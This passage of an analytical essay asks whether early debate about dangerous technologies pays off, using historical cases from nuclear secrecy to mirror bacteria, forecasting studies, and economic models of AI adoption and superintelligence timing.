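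The broad class is a fair place to start when people know nothing specific about a new technology, and its defenders can argue that it is then the best guide. But people usually know something specific, such as whether the technology can copy itself, how many people could use it, and whether they could switch it off.

A narrower class helps only if it is the right one. Admiral William Leahy, a senior adviser to President Truman, said, speaking "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Every explosive he knew released chemical energy, and a few kilograms of such material can't destroy a city. He judged the bomb by that narrow class, but it worked by a different process. Nielsen observes that such a bomb would have seemed impossible to anyone who had never heard of nuclear physics.

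Particle accelerators are an example of a good comparison. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Bostrom looked at fears that a collision in an accelerator could create something that destroys the Earth. Cosmic rays produce similar collisions much more often than accelerators do. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated that disasters of this kind happen naturally less than once in a billion years. They avoided the selection effect by using the Earth's fairly late formation. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier. Since accelerators would cause them at most a thousandth as often as nature does, the risk is below one in a trillion a year. For eight billion people, that is less than 0.1 expected deaths per decade.

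Advanced AI has no long record in nature, so people have to compare it with things that are less similar. It is software, and most software failures have been small enough to repair. It is also a general technology like electricity, so it might bring large benefits and a difficult period of adjustment. A more worrying comparison is with the arrival of a more capable species. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors note that our ancestors probably drove some other human species to extinction. But those species did not design our ancestors or test them first, and there are too few cases to calculate a risk. Anyone who predicts AI's effects from one of these comparisons still has to explain why AI would do good or harm in the same way.

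## How well early warnings have done outside AI

Debating a technology before it exists can help only if people already know enough to say something true about it. Researchers have tested whether people do by checking old forecasts against what happened.

### Scores for long-range forecasts

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked predictions that looked at least ten years ahead. Her team at the consultancy Bryce found 761 forecasts specific enough to assess, in 16 documents such as the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth*, and could determine whether 435 of them had come true. A forecast with a single date counted as right if its error was at most 30 per cent of the forecast period, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. By this test, 152 of the 435 forecasts came true, or 35 per cent. The rate was 37 per cent for forecasts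 about technology and 18 per cent for those about the economy.

The method of forecasting mattered more than how far ahead people looked. Forecasters who extended a measured trend were right 48 per cent of the time, while those who relied on expert opinion were right 16 per cent of the time. Mullins calculated that random guesses would be right 21 per cent of the time, and concluded that every method did better than that. Her test doesn't support this conclusion for expert opinion, because she tested only whether a method did significantly worse than guessing, and a method can score slightly below guessing and still pass. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, so the low score may reflect that panel more than experts in general.

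Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy and learned less from it than he had hoped. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he finds the comparison with random guesses unconvincing, because anyone can score well by predicting things that are nearly certain, and the old forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. Many forecasts were also too vague to score. For example, the RAND panel expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could describe a chess computer or something far more capable. The forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts.

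The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided some of these problems by asking experts for probabilities on questions with fixed answers. In 2023 he and his colleagues reported on forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change.

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research scored predictions that three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, made in their non-fiction. Most of the predictions looked at least thirty years ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who asked for the study, wrote on his blog Cold Takes that he wanted people who had thought about the future but were not famous for having been right about it. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35 per cent. Karnofsky thought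 many of Asimov's successes were hard to foresee, while Heinlein's included easy ones, such as the prediction that nobody would travel through time.

These scores depend heavily on who does the scoring. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that a giant radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. The scorers first marked this correct, but changed it to ambiguous after a reader objected that Heinlein meant a central computer actively controlling the planes, which would make it wrong. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 per cent accuracy on a list of his predictions, but the programmer Dan Luu scored the same list at 7 per cent.

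Computing seems easier to forecast than most subjects. Albright (2002) reported on 100 technology forecasts from 1967, of which fewer than half proved good and timely. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communications were correct, because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful and continued to. This agrees with Mullins's result for trends and gives some support to Nordmann's view that foresight is respectable when it extends a process already under way.

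None of these studies measures how well people foresee dangers. A hit rate is the share of forecasts that came true, so it leaves out important events that nobody forecast. Warnings that get the danger right but the date wrong also lower the hit rate, though they may still be useful, as Wiener's were. Hit rates also don't show whether anyone could have acted on the forecasts, which requires looking at what people did with particular warnings.

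### Szilard and the atomic bomb

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists attempts to deal with a new kind of danger at least fifteen years ahead, while most scientists were unconcerned. It has only four entries, and not all of them fully meet the criteria. One is a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells about atomic war, and the other three are the work of the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard.

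In 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb, Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons from one nucleus break up others and release more neutrons. He wanted the British government to keep the patent secret. The War Office refused, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936, after he explained that the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones.

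Other physicists paid little attention because Szilard's idea presumed a phenomenon that nobody had yet observed, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. Szilard tested several elements, and none worked. In December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty that it no longer needed to keep the patent secret. A few weeks later he heard that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus, and he cabled the Admiralty asking it to disregard his letter.

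He then tried to stop physicists from publishing. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and, by his own account in *The Intellectual Migration*, proposed that British, French and American physicists discuss chain reactions only in private. In March, two groups at Columbia University and Joliot-Curie's team found that uranium releases about two neutrons for each one it absorbs, which made a chain reaction look possible. Enrico Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard and Edward Teller did not, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history on an American government site. Joliot-Curie settled the argument by publishing his own results.

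An agreement like this fails if a single group refuses. If ten laboratories could make a discovery, and each had a 90 per cent chance of keeping it quiet, the chance that all of them would is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent.

Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of AI. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concludes that Joliot-Curie's paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, and that Szilard's patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military in it.

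Secrecy worked better in 1940, when American journals agreed to hold back papers on fission. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish the finding that pure graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German physicists tested graphite in 1941, got a discouraging result from impure samples, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much difference this made. Supporters of secrecy also had not expected that the lack of papers would itself be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

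Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. She is also sceptical about the effect of the letter he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. It led to a government committee on uranium, but that committee doesn't seem to be why the American programme later sped up.

Almost everything useful Szilard did came after the discovery of fission, when he had an experiment to point to. This supports Hanson's view that control requires detail. But Szilard had already been thinking about chain reactions for five years, so he understood what the discovery meant within days and had his proposal for secrecy ready before anyone had measured how many neutrons fission released.

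### Recombinant DNA

An early warning about combining the DNA of different species concerned a specific experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to insert DNA from a monkey virus, which can cause tumours in rodents, into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague objected. Very few people could have done it then. Janet Mertz, a student in Berg's laboratory, later found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA so that the pieces easily stick together. According to *The Biorisk Question*, an article from the biotechnology company Asimov, the hazards had seemed distant until her discovery removed the technical barriers.

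In July 1974 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Berg, asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments, and they did. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume. According to an account on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian advocacy group, they graded experiments by risk. The most dangerous remained off limits, and the others could go ahead in laboratories with suitable precautions, such as sealed cabinets or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned this system into formal rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the work was safe.

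Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, examines how similar the conference was to preparing for advanced AI. The two are not very similar in timing, because biologists already had the technique when they called for the pause, and they could do small experiments to find out whether it was dangerous. Asilomar is therefore better evidence for acting promptly once a system exists than for debating the risks decades ahead.

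The pause was also easier to keep than Szilard's secrecy. It lasted only about seven months, no war was coming, and the people it delayed expected to resume their experiments. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, soon regretted it because the feared accidents had not happened. He may have been right that the danger was small, but no one had shown this in 1974, and the delay was a fairly small sacrifice for time to work out precautions.

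A more serious criticism is that the Asilomar organisers set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering people. The secret Soviet weapons programme later used the new methods. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking responsibility* argues that letting scientists govern themselves won public acceptance for a while but eventually led to distrust. Marken, in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, points out that people at Asilomar equated safety with keeping organisms inside the laboratory, which doesn't help with crops or microbes meant for release.

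### Nanotechnology and mirror bacteria

The debate about molecular nanotechnology began at a much earlier stage of the technology's development. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that if such machines escaped and could feed on ordinary matter, they might consume the living world. Newspapers called this "grey goo".

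Nobody had a design for a molecular assembler, so the debate was mostly about whether one was possible. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued that mechanical fingers would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms. Eric Drexler replied that living cells assemble molecules precisely without fingers. They published a long exchange in 2003 but did not reach agreement, and neither side could build an experiment that could have settled the question.

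People took some precautions in response to the warning. In 2000 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published guidelines against machines that could copy themselves in the wild. In 2004 Drexler co-wrote a paper arguing that manufacturers would have no need for self-copying machines. Forty years after his book, nobody has built an assembler of the kind he described, so the guidelines have not yet had such a machine to apply to.

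Although grey goo has not materialised, the debate about it led experts to identify a more immediate danger. In 2003, while grey goo was in the news, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. The academies saw no realistic prospect of self-copying machines. They concentrated on ordinary nanoparticles, which companies were already putting into products, and recommended that regulators treat them as new chemicals. In 2008 researchers found that long carbon nanotubes affected the lining of mice's abdomens much as asbestos does.

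Mirror bacteria are equally hypothetical, but researchers know far more about how they might do harm. Many of life's molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that such an organism might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because immune defences recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. The scientists thought it would take at least ten years to build one, and recommended that nobody try unless compelling new evidence showed it was safe.

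Biologists can test parts of this argument without making the organism. They can already synthesise mirror proteins, and they know that the enzymes that break down ordinary proteins have difficulty with mirror ones. A mirror bacterium could not digest many natural nutrients, and it is harder to test whether it would find enough food to spread. So the warning could be wrong, but people can narrow down how, which Drexler and Smalley never managed.

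The warning also came from people whose own research was at stake. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research should stop, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The hardest question has been whether to stop earlier, for example before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome would make it much easier to produce mirror molecules, which chemists want because they could become long-lasting drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. As of October 2026 nobody has announced a mirror bacterium, but creating one is probably ten years off, so this is little evidence that the restraint has worked.

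### Leaded petrol

Early warnings about leaded petrol were correct but had almost no effect. American garages began selling it in February 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925 while the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, held an inquiry.

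Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale University, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He was describing almost exactly the dilemma that Collingridge set out in his book 55 years later. The Surgeon General's committee examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over a few months, found no good grounds for a ban, and urged the government to keep studying the effects as more cars came into use. The government did not pay for those studies, and for the next forty years most research on the subject depended on money from the lead and motor industries. American regulators did not order the first reductions in the lead content of petrol until 1973.

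More debate in 1925 would not necessarily have changed this. The participants knew the right question, which was how much harm small amounts of lead do over many years, but no one had both the money and the independence to answer it. Having a working product to examine was not enough to answer the question.

Thomas Midgley, who discovered the lead additive, also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The warning about CFCs was more successful than the one about lead. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift upwards and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit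 CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, 13 years after the warning. The agreement was easier to reach because a few companies made most of the gas and expected to be able to sell substitutes.

| Case | When debate began | What people knew | What they did | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrecy | 11 years before the first bomb | A chain reaction was possible in principle, but not in which element | Secret patent, then a campaign against publishing | No in 1939, largely yes from 1940 |
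| Recombinant DNA | As the technique came into use | How to combine DNA, but not how dangerous the results were | Short pause, then rules graded by risk | Yes, until regulators relaxed the rules |
| Molecular nanotechnology | At least 40 years before any assembler | Very little; experts disputed whether it was possible | Voluntary guidelines | Nobody has had to follow them |
| Mirror bacteria | Probably ten years or more ahead | How immune systems recognise microbes, but not how far a mirror cell would spread | Some scientists gave up the goal; a UNESCO committee recommended a moratorium | So far, after less than two years |
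| Leaded petrol | About two years after sales began | Lead is poisonous, but not what small doses do over time | Sales stopped during an inquiry, then resumed | No |

Five well-known cases can't give a success rate, and history might have gone differently in each. Ord (2022) compares the history of the atomic bomb to another traveller's account of a nearby country, which can point out dangers but is not a map. Still, the cases suggest that how early a warning comes matters less than whether people understand how the harm would happen. Drexler's warning was the earliest relative to the technology and has been the least useful. The warning about mirror bacteria may also be decades early, but it rests on biology that researchers can check now. Correct knowledge did little good when the people who had to act on it could gain by ignoring it, as the petrol companies did.

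### How many warnings were false

Looking at famous cases can also give too favourable an impression of warnings, because people forget the ones that came to nothing. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, published two large collections of case studies called *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. Most describe warnings that proved right but that governments ignored. For example, a British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain didn't ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. The collections are good evidence that ignoring a warning can be disastrous, but they don't show how often warnings are right, because the editors mostly chose hazards that everyone now accepts are real.

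The 2013 volume includes an attempt to deal with this. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if the authorities had acted on the warning and later evidence had shown that there was no significant danger. Just four met this test, or

4/88 ≈ 4.5 per cent.

The four false alarms concerned a swine flu epidemic expected in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a disease of American maize. In most of the other cases, the danger was real, the evidence was still unsettled, or the authorities had imposed no restrictions.

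The 88 cases were all ones that somebody had already called false alarms, so the count shows that critics of precaution have often used bad examples, not that 95 per cent of warnings are right. The definition of a false alarm also excludes many warnings that most people would call mistaken. It excludes grey goo, because no government restricted assemblers, and any substance whose dangers remain unproven after decades of study, even though every such substance might turn out to be harmless. If half the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms could be several times higher.

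False alarms can do harm too. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread. Several hundred of them developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary but sometimes fatal, and the vaccine probably caused many of those cases.

### What caution can cost

Critics of precaution have a better argument than their lists of false alarms, which is that a rule against a real danger can still do more harm than good if it makes people lose something valuable. Hansen and Tickner asked whether a danger was real, which doesn't settle whether a rule against it did more good than harm. The losses are easy to overlook because people who would have benefited from a product that never reached the market usually don't know it, whereas people injured by a product may sue or appear in the news.

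India blocked a type of genetically modified aubergine that neighbouring Bangladesh allowed, which makes an unusually direct comparison possible. Indian researchers and a seed company developed the plants, which produce a protein against a common caterpillar. India's regulators approved them in 2009, but the environment minister imposed an indefinite moratorium in February 2010, after public protests. Bangladesh approved the same technology in 2013. A later trial there gave the modified seeds to randomly chosen villages. The farmers who grew them harvested over 40 per cent more, and spent over a third less on pesticides, than farmers with ordinary seeds. Indian farmers have gone without gains of this kind for 16 years. They have also avoided whatever risks the plants carry, though the American National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2016 that there was no good evidence that modified crops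 already on sale were more dangerous to eat than other crops.

The best-known estimate of such losses is less secure. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of delays to golden rice, which could reduce blindness and death from vitamin A deficiency. Their figure assumes that farmers could have been growing the rice since the early 2000s. But the first version contained too little of the nutrient to be much use, a better one appeared only in 2005, and breeders then had difficulty producing local varieties with good yields. Caution was therefore not responsible for all the lost years. Opponents did cause some of the delay. Philippine regulators approved the rice for farmers in 2021, and a court withdrew permission in 2024 after campaigners sued.

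Critics can also overlook gains from caution. Limits on CFCs gave chemical companies a reason to develop substitutes, and warnings about recombinant DNA led biologists to develop safer laboratory strains. A fair count would include these gains as well as losses such as the aubergines.

The losses in the aubergine case came from India's binding moratorium, which had no end date and did not specify what evidence would be enough to lift it. The biologists who stopped work in 1974, by contrast, had already planned the meeting at which they would decide how to start again. The case does not show that India debated too early, because the public hearings that officials held in seven cities before the moratorium would not on their own have deprived any farmer of the seeds.

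## What it costs to wait and what it costs to act early

Acting too early and acting too late can both do permanent damage. Even if India's government lifted its moratorium on genetically modified aubergines tomorrow, farmers would not get back the harvests they have gone without. Children who breathed fumes from leaded petrol did not recover when governments banned it. Economists have worked out how a government should choose when either mistake could be permanent, and several have recently applied the method to AI.

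### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the central idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a government deciding whether to develop a natural area before it knows how much people will value the area later. They found that if development is permanent and better information is coming, the government should be more reluctant to develop than if it only compared expected benefits.

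Suppose that a dam would be worth 100, and that the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either nothing or 180, with equal chances. The valley's expected value is 90, so the dam looks like the better choice. But suppose the government could learn the valley's true value by waiting a year, and that the delay would reduce the value of the dam to 95. It would then keep the valley if it proved valuable and build the dam if it didn't, for an expected value of

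0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 95 = 137.5.

Waiting is therefore worth 37.5 more than building immediately. The gain comes from option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

The case for waiting depends on the government learning something during the wait. If it learned nothing, it would lose 5 by waiting. The case also depends on the dam being permanent. If engineers could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, the government should build it immediately and sell a year's electricity while it found out what the valley was worth.

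People on both sides of the argument about timing can appeal to option value, the benefit of putting off a step that is hard to undo. Those who want early restrictions think the technology is that step, while those who want to wait think the restrictions are. The economist Robert Pindyck described this conflict for climate policy in 2000. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early, but a power company can't recover the money it spends on cleaner equipment, which is a reason to wait until the danger is clearer. Which reason is stronger depends on the size of each loss.

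### A worked example

Suppose that adopting a safeguard against some danger early costs a government 10, and that there is a 0.3 chance the danger is real. If it is real and no safeguard is working, the government has to act late, which costs 60. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 0.3 × 60 = 18.

An early safeguard may fail, because the people designing it know little about the technology. If it works with chance q, acting early costs

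10 + 0.3(1 − q)60 = 28 − 18q,

which is less than 18 if q is above 0.56. Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma appear in this sum. The information problem makes q low, and the power problem makes late action expensive.

If acting late costs 1,040 instead of 60, waiting costs 312, and early action is worthwhile if q is above 10/312, or about 0.03. Two people could therefore agree that the danger has a 30 per cent chance of being real and an early law a 20 per cent chance of working, yet disagree about passing it because one expects waiting to risk an expensive clean-up and the other expects it to risk a catastrophe.

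The 3 per cent threshold, which seems low enough to justify almost any law, applies only if a failed safeguard does no harm beyond its cost. If failure also made the danger a tenth worse, for example by driving research into secret laboratories, q would have to be above 12 per cent, which is still low but four times the original threshold.

Now go back to the smaller danger, and suppose that q is only 0.4. Acting early costs 20.8, so the government should wait. But if it can first spend 1 on deliberation that raises q to 0.7, the total cost of thinking and then acting is

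1 + 10 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 60 = 16.4,

which is less than the cost of waiting. Early thought can therefore pay where early law alone would not.

Deliberation has to raise q substantially to justify its cost. If it raised q only to 0.6, deliberating and then acting would cost 18.2, slightly more than waiting. Hanson and Nordmann would doubt that discussing a machine nobody has built could improve a law even that much. They would probably be right about the debate over molecular assemblers, but the biologists studying mirror bacteria have already identified specific steps where research could stop.

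Deliberation can also help a government that decides to wait. If a plan prepared in advance reduced the cost of late action from 60 to 50, preparing it and then waiting would cost 1 + 0.3 × 50 = 16, slightly less than acting early.

### Four models of how fast to adopt AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that makes output grow faster but could cause a disaster. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to the new one, but if a disaster comes, some won't be able to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely.

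In their main example, the chance of disaster starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. After t quiet years, the chance that one is still coming is

0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8),

or about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. If the disaster happened, half the industries using the technology would be stuck with it, and each would do harm worth between one and five times its output. The best policy is to begin with the industries that could do least harm and then speed up as confidence grows. With the old technology improving by 2 per cent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

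In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people should adopt a better technology more slowly, for two reasons. First, they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage, so the harm in industries that can't switch back from it grows as quickly as the benefits. Second, if most of the benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

The result depends heavily on the discount rate, which is how much less output counts for each year it lies in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman set it at 4 per cent, just above the faster technology's growth rate. If we set it at 5 per cent, their formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, so the paradox disappears from this example. They also show that the paradox doesn't hold if the harm is small compared with the benefits. The case for gradual adoption is more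 robust than the case for slowing down as the technology improves.

Without regulation, firms in this model adopt the technology too soon because they bear only part of the harm. More dangerous industries may also adopt it before safer ones. For example, a social media company could profit from disinformation that damages democracy. A uniform tax across industries would slow adoption without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting the less dangerous industries choose when to adopt and barring the others until a set date. This requires a regulator to have some idea in advance of where the harm would be greatest.

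They assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning". He contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only when people use AI in the real world. Suppose that a year of full adoption brings a benefit of 1 but does harm of 3 if AI is dangerous, and that there is a 40 per cent chance that it is. The expected result for one year is

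1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2,

so a government that looked no further would forbid it. But if a year's use shows whether AI is dangerous, and people can then stop using it, the second year has an expected value of 0.6. The two years together are worth 0.4, so it is better to adopt AI partly in order to find out.

If people can't stop, the same gamble loses 0.2 in both years. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, optimists about AI should adopt it more slowly than they otherwise would, and mild pessimists may still accept limited use in order to learn.

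Different harms from the same AI system can fall on different sides of this distinction. Laboratory testers can find out whether a chatbot gives useful advice on making a poison, but not how it affects pupils' motivation over several years, because, as Gans points out, such effects depend on how people change their behaviour in response. A government might therefore have good reason to delay one use of a system while encouraging another. Learning by doing also doesn't work for harms that would leave nobody alive to use what was learned.

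Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a compromise in which a company first releases its system to a limited number of users. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. Economists usually recommend taxing a harmful product so its maker takes the harm into account. But a developer who is sure its system is harmless expects to pay little under such a tax, and the regulator can't see how sure the developer is. Guerreiro and his colleagues conclude that the regulator should instead decide whether to require a trial, then use the results to allow full release or order the company to withdraw the system.

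Financial regulators already do something similar. In 2015, Britain's regulator began letting firms test new products on small numbers of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since done the same. Guerreiro and his colleagues also point to Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model. In their model, a trial with too few users may produce no information, and for some systems only a release to the whole population would be certain to produce it.

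In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both learning from use and learning from the passage of time. They assume that nobody can reverse the technology's spread, and that the firm developing it cares less about harm, or gains more from success, than society does. They prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case outcome by capping how far the technology may spread in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. Such a firm usually wants to go faster than society would choose, so if it goes slower than the cap allows, it has probably learned something discouraging, or expects to, and the regulator doesn't need to intervene.

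| Model | How people learn about the harm | Can they stop using the technology? | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | As time passes | Not in some industries | Start slowly with the least dangerous uses |
| Gans | From use or from laboratory tests | He considers both cases | Adopt faster if use is informative and people can stop |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | From a limited release | Yes, after a trial | Require a trial where the risk is uncertain enough |
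| Koh and Sanguanmoo | From use and as time passes | No | Cap the rate of growth and adjust the cap |

All four models concern binding action, but they also bear on early debate because each assumes that the regulator starts with estimates of how likely and how large the harm is. A real government has no such estimates until somebody produces them. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap also requires a way to measure how far a technology has spread. For AI, this could be the number of users or the computing power a company uses, but neither is a close measure of danger.

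### When delay costs lives

In these models, the main harm from delay is lost output, but Nick Bostrom, who proposed the urn of inventions, argues that it is lost lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers when to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure nearly all of them. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

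His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose that launching it also brings a risk x of killing everyone at once. It increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97 per cent.

If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

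People could also wait while researchers make the launch safer, so Bostrom does not conclude that they should accept a 97 per cent risk. Suppose that the risk is 20 per cent and a year's work would reduce it to 18. In Bostrom's model, each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year. Someone alive now has an 80 per cent chance of benefiting from an immediate launch, and a 0.975 × 0.82 ≈ 80 per cent chance after a year's delay, so there is no reason to wait. If the risk were 50 per cent and a year's work reduced it to 45, the delay would raise the chance of benefiting from 50 to about 54 per cent. In most of the cases he examines, the best delay is a few years at most.

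However, a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is too high for a short delay. About 170,000 of the world's 8.3 billion people die each day, which is about 0.75 per cent of humanity a year. Bostrom's model spreads the deaths of people alive today evenly over time, but most of them will die decades from now. At the actual rate, the same calculation favours waiting until the risk falls to about 7 per cent, or somewhat more as today's population ages. If the risk fell by a tenth each year, it would take about ten years to fall from 20 per cent to 7 per cent.

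Bostrom then considers a more realistic pattern of safety research. Before a working system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it directly and perhaps get its help, so he expects progress to be rapid for a few weeks or months and then slow down. For many cases, he advises developing the system quickly, then pausing briefly before putting it to use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Like McCarthy and Hanson, he thinks people will learn most from a concrete system. But the plan works only if the system is safe to keep and study, and if its owners are willing to pause just when using it would be most profitable.

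He also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. It could push research into military programmes or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that progress would be sudden when it ended. He gives no probabilities for these, so the list is a good reason to design a pause carefully but weak evidence that pauses do more harm than good.

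Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* alarmed the mathematician Olle Haggstrom. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that it counts only people alive now, although Bostrom is well known for arguing that future generations matter enormously. If future generations count and civilisation could last a million years, a one-year delay loses only about a millionth of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. Bostrom says he left such considerations out. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader predicted that people would quote it as a case for acceleration anyway. The reply was that Bostrom does not endorse this narrow view as the whole truth, but thinks it worth examining as part of a more complicated one.

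Haggstrom also thinks that the calculation ignores what people want. He expects that most would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. If a long life is worth k times as much to someone as the life they expect now, the greatest risk they should accept is 1 − 1/k. Bostrom's 97 per cent comes from valuing 1,400 years 35 times as highly as 40. Someone who thought it twice as good would accept at most 50 per cent, and someone who refused a 1 per cent risk would have to think it barely better at all. That is hard to believe of a person who cares only about their own life. It makes sense for people who also care about descendants they will never meet, and Bostrom's calculation leaves that concern out. (He does allow for people gaining less from each extra year, but only mildly.)

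Haggstrom's third objection is about consent, as he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, but he points out that people's interests conflict, because the old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait. A majority that voted for delay would be deciding for them too. Still, a vote to wait is reversible, unlike a launch that went wrong.

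The case for haste is weaker if people can live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90 per cent within five years, it might be reasonable to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and most of his results assume that it won't happen.

### Decisions that people can correct

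Collingridge's answer to his dilemma was to stop relying on forecasts of harm. In *The Social Control of Technology*, he advised people to prefer decisions they can easily correct, and technologies that do little damage if they turn out to be mistakes. For example, a country that orders one enormous power station may find ten years later that it doesn't need the electricity. If it builds small stations one after another instead, it may pay more for each unit of power, but it can stop when it has enough.

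If the government in the worked example followed this advice and spent 2 on keeping the technology easy to change, and this cut the cost of late action from 60 to 40, waiting would cost 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 14. That is less than any of the other plans would cost, and it doesn't require anyone to guess which safeguard will work.

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it, but a company that publishes the model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can go back to its radiologists, as long as it still employs some. But a society that relies on a few companies' closed models may find it hard to stop using them, even though the companies can still withdraw them.

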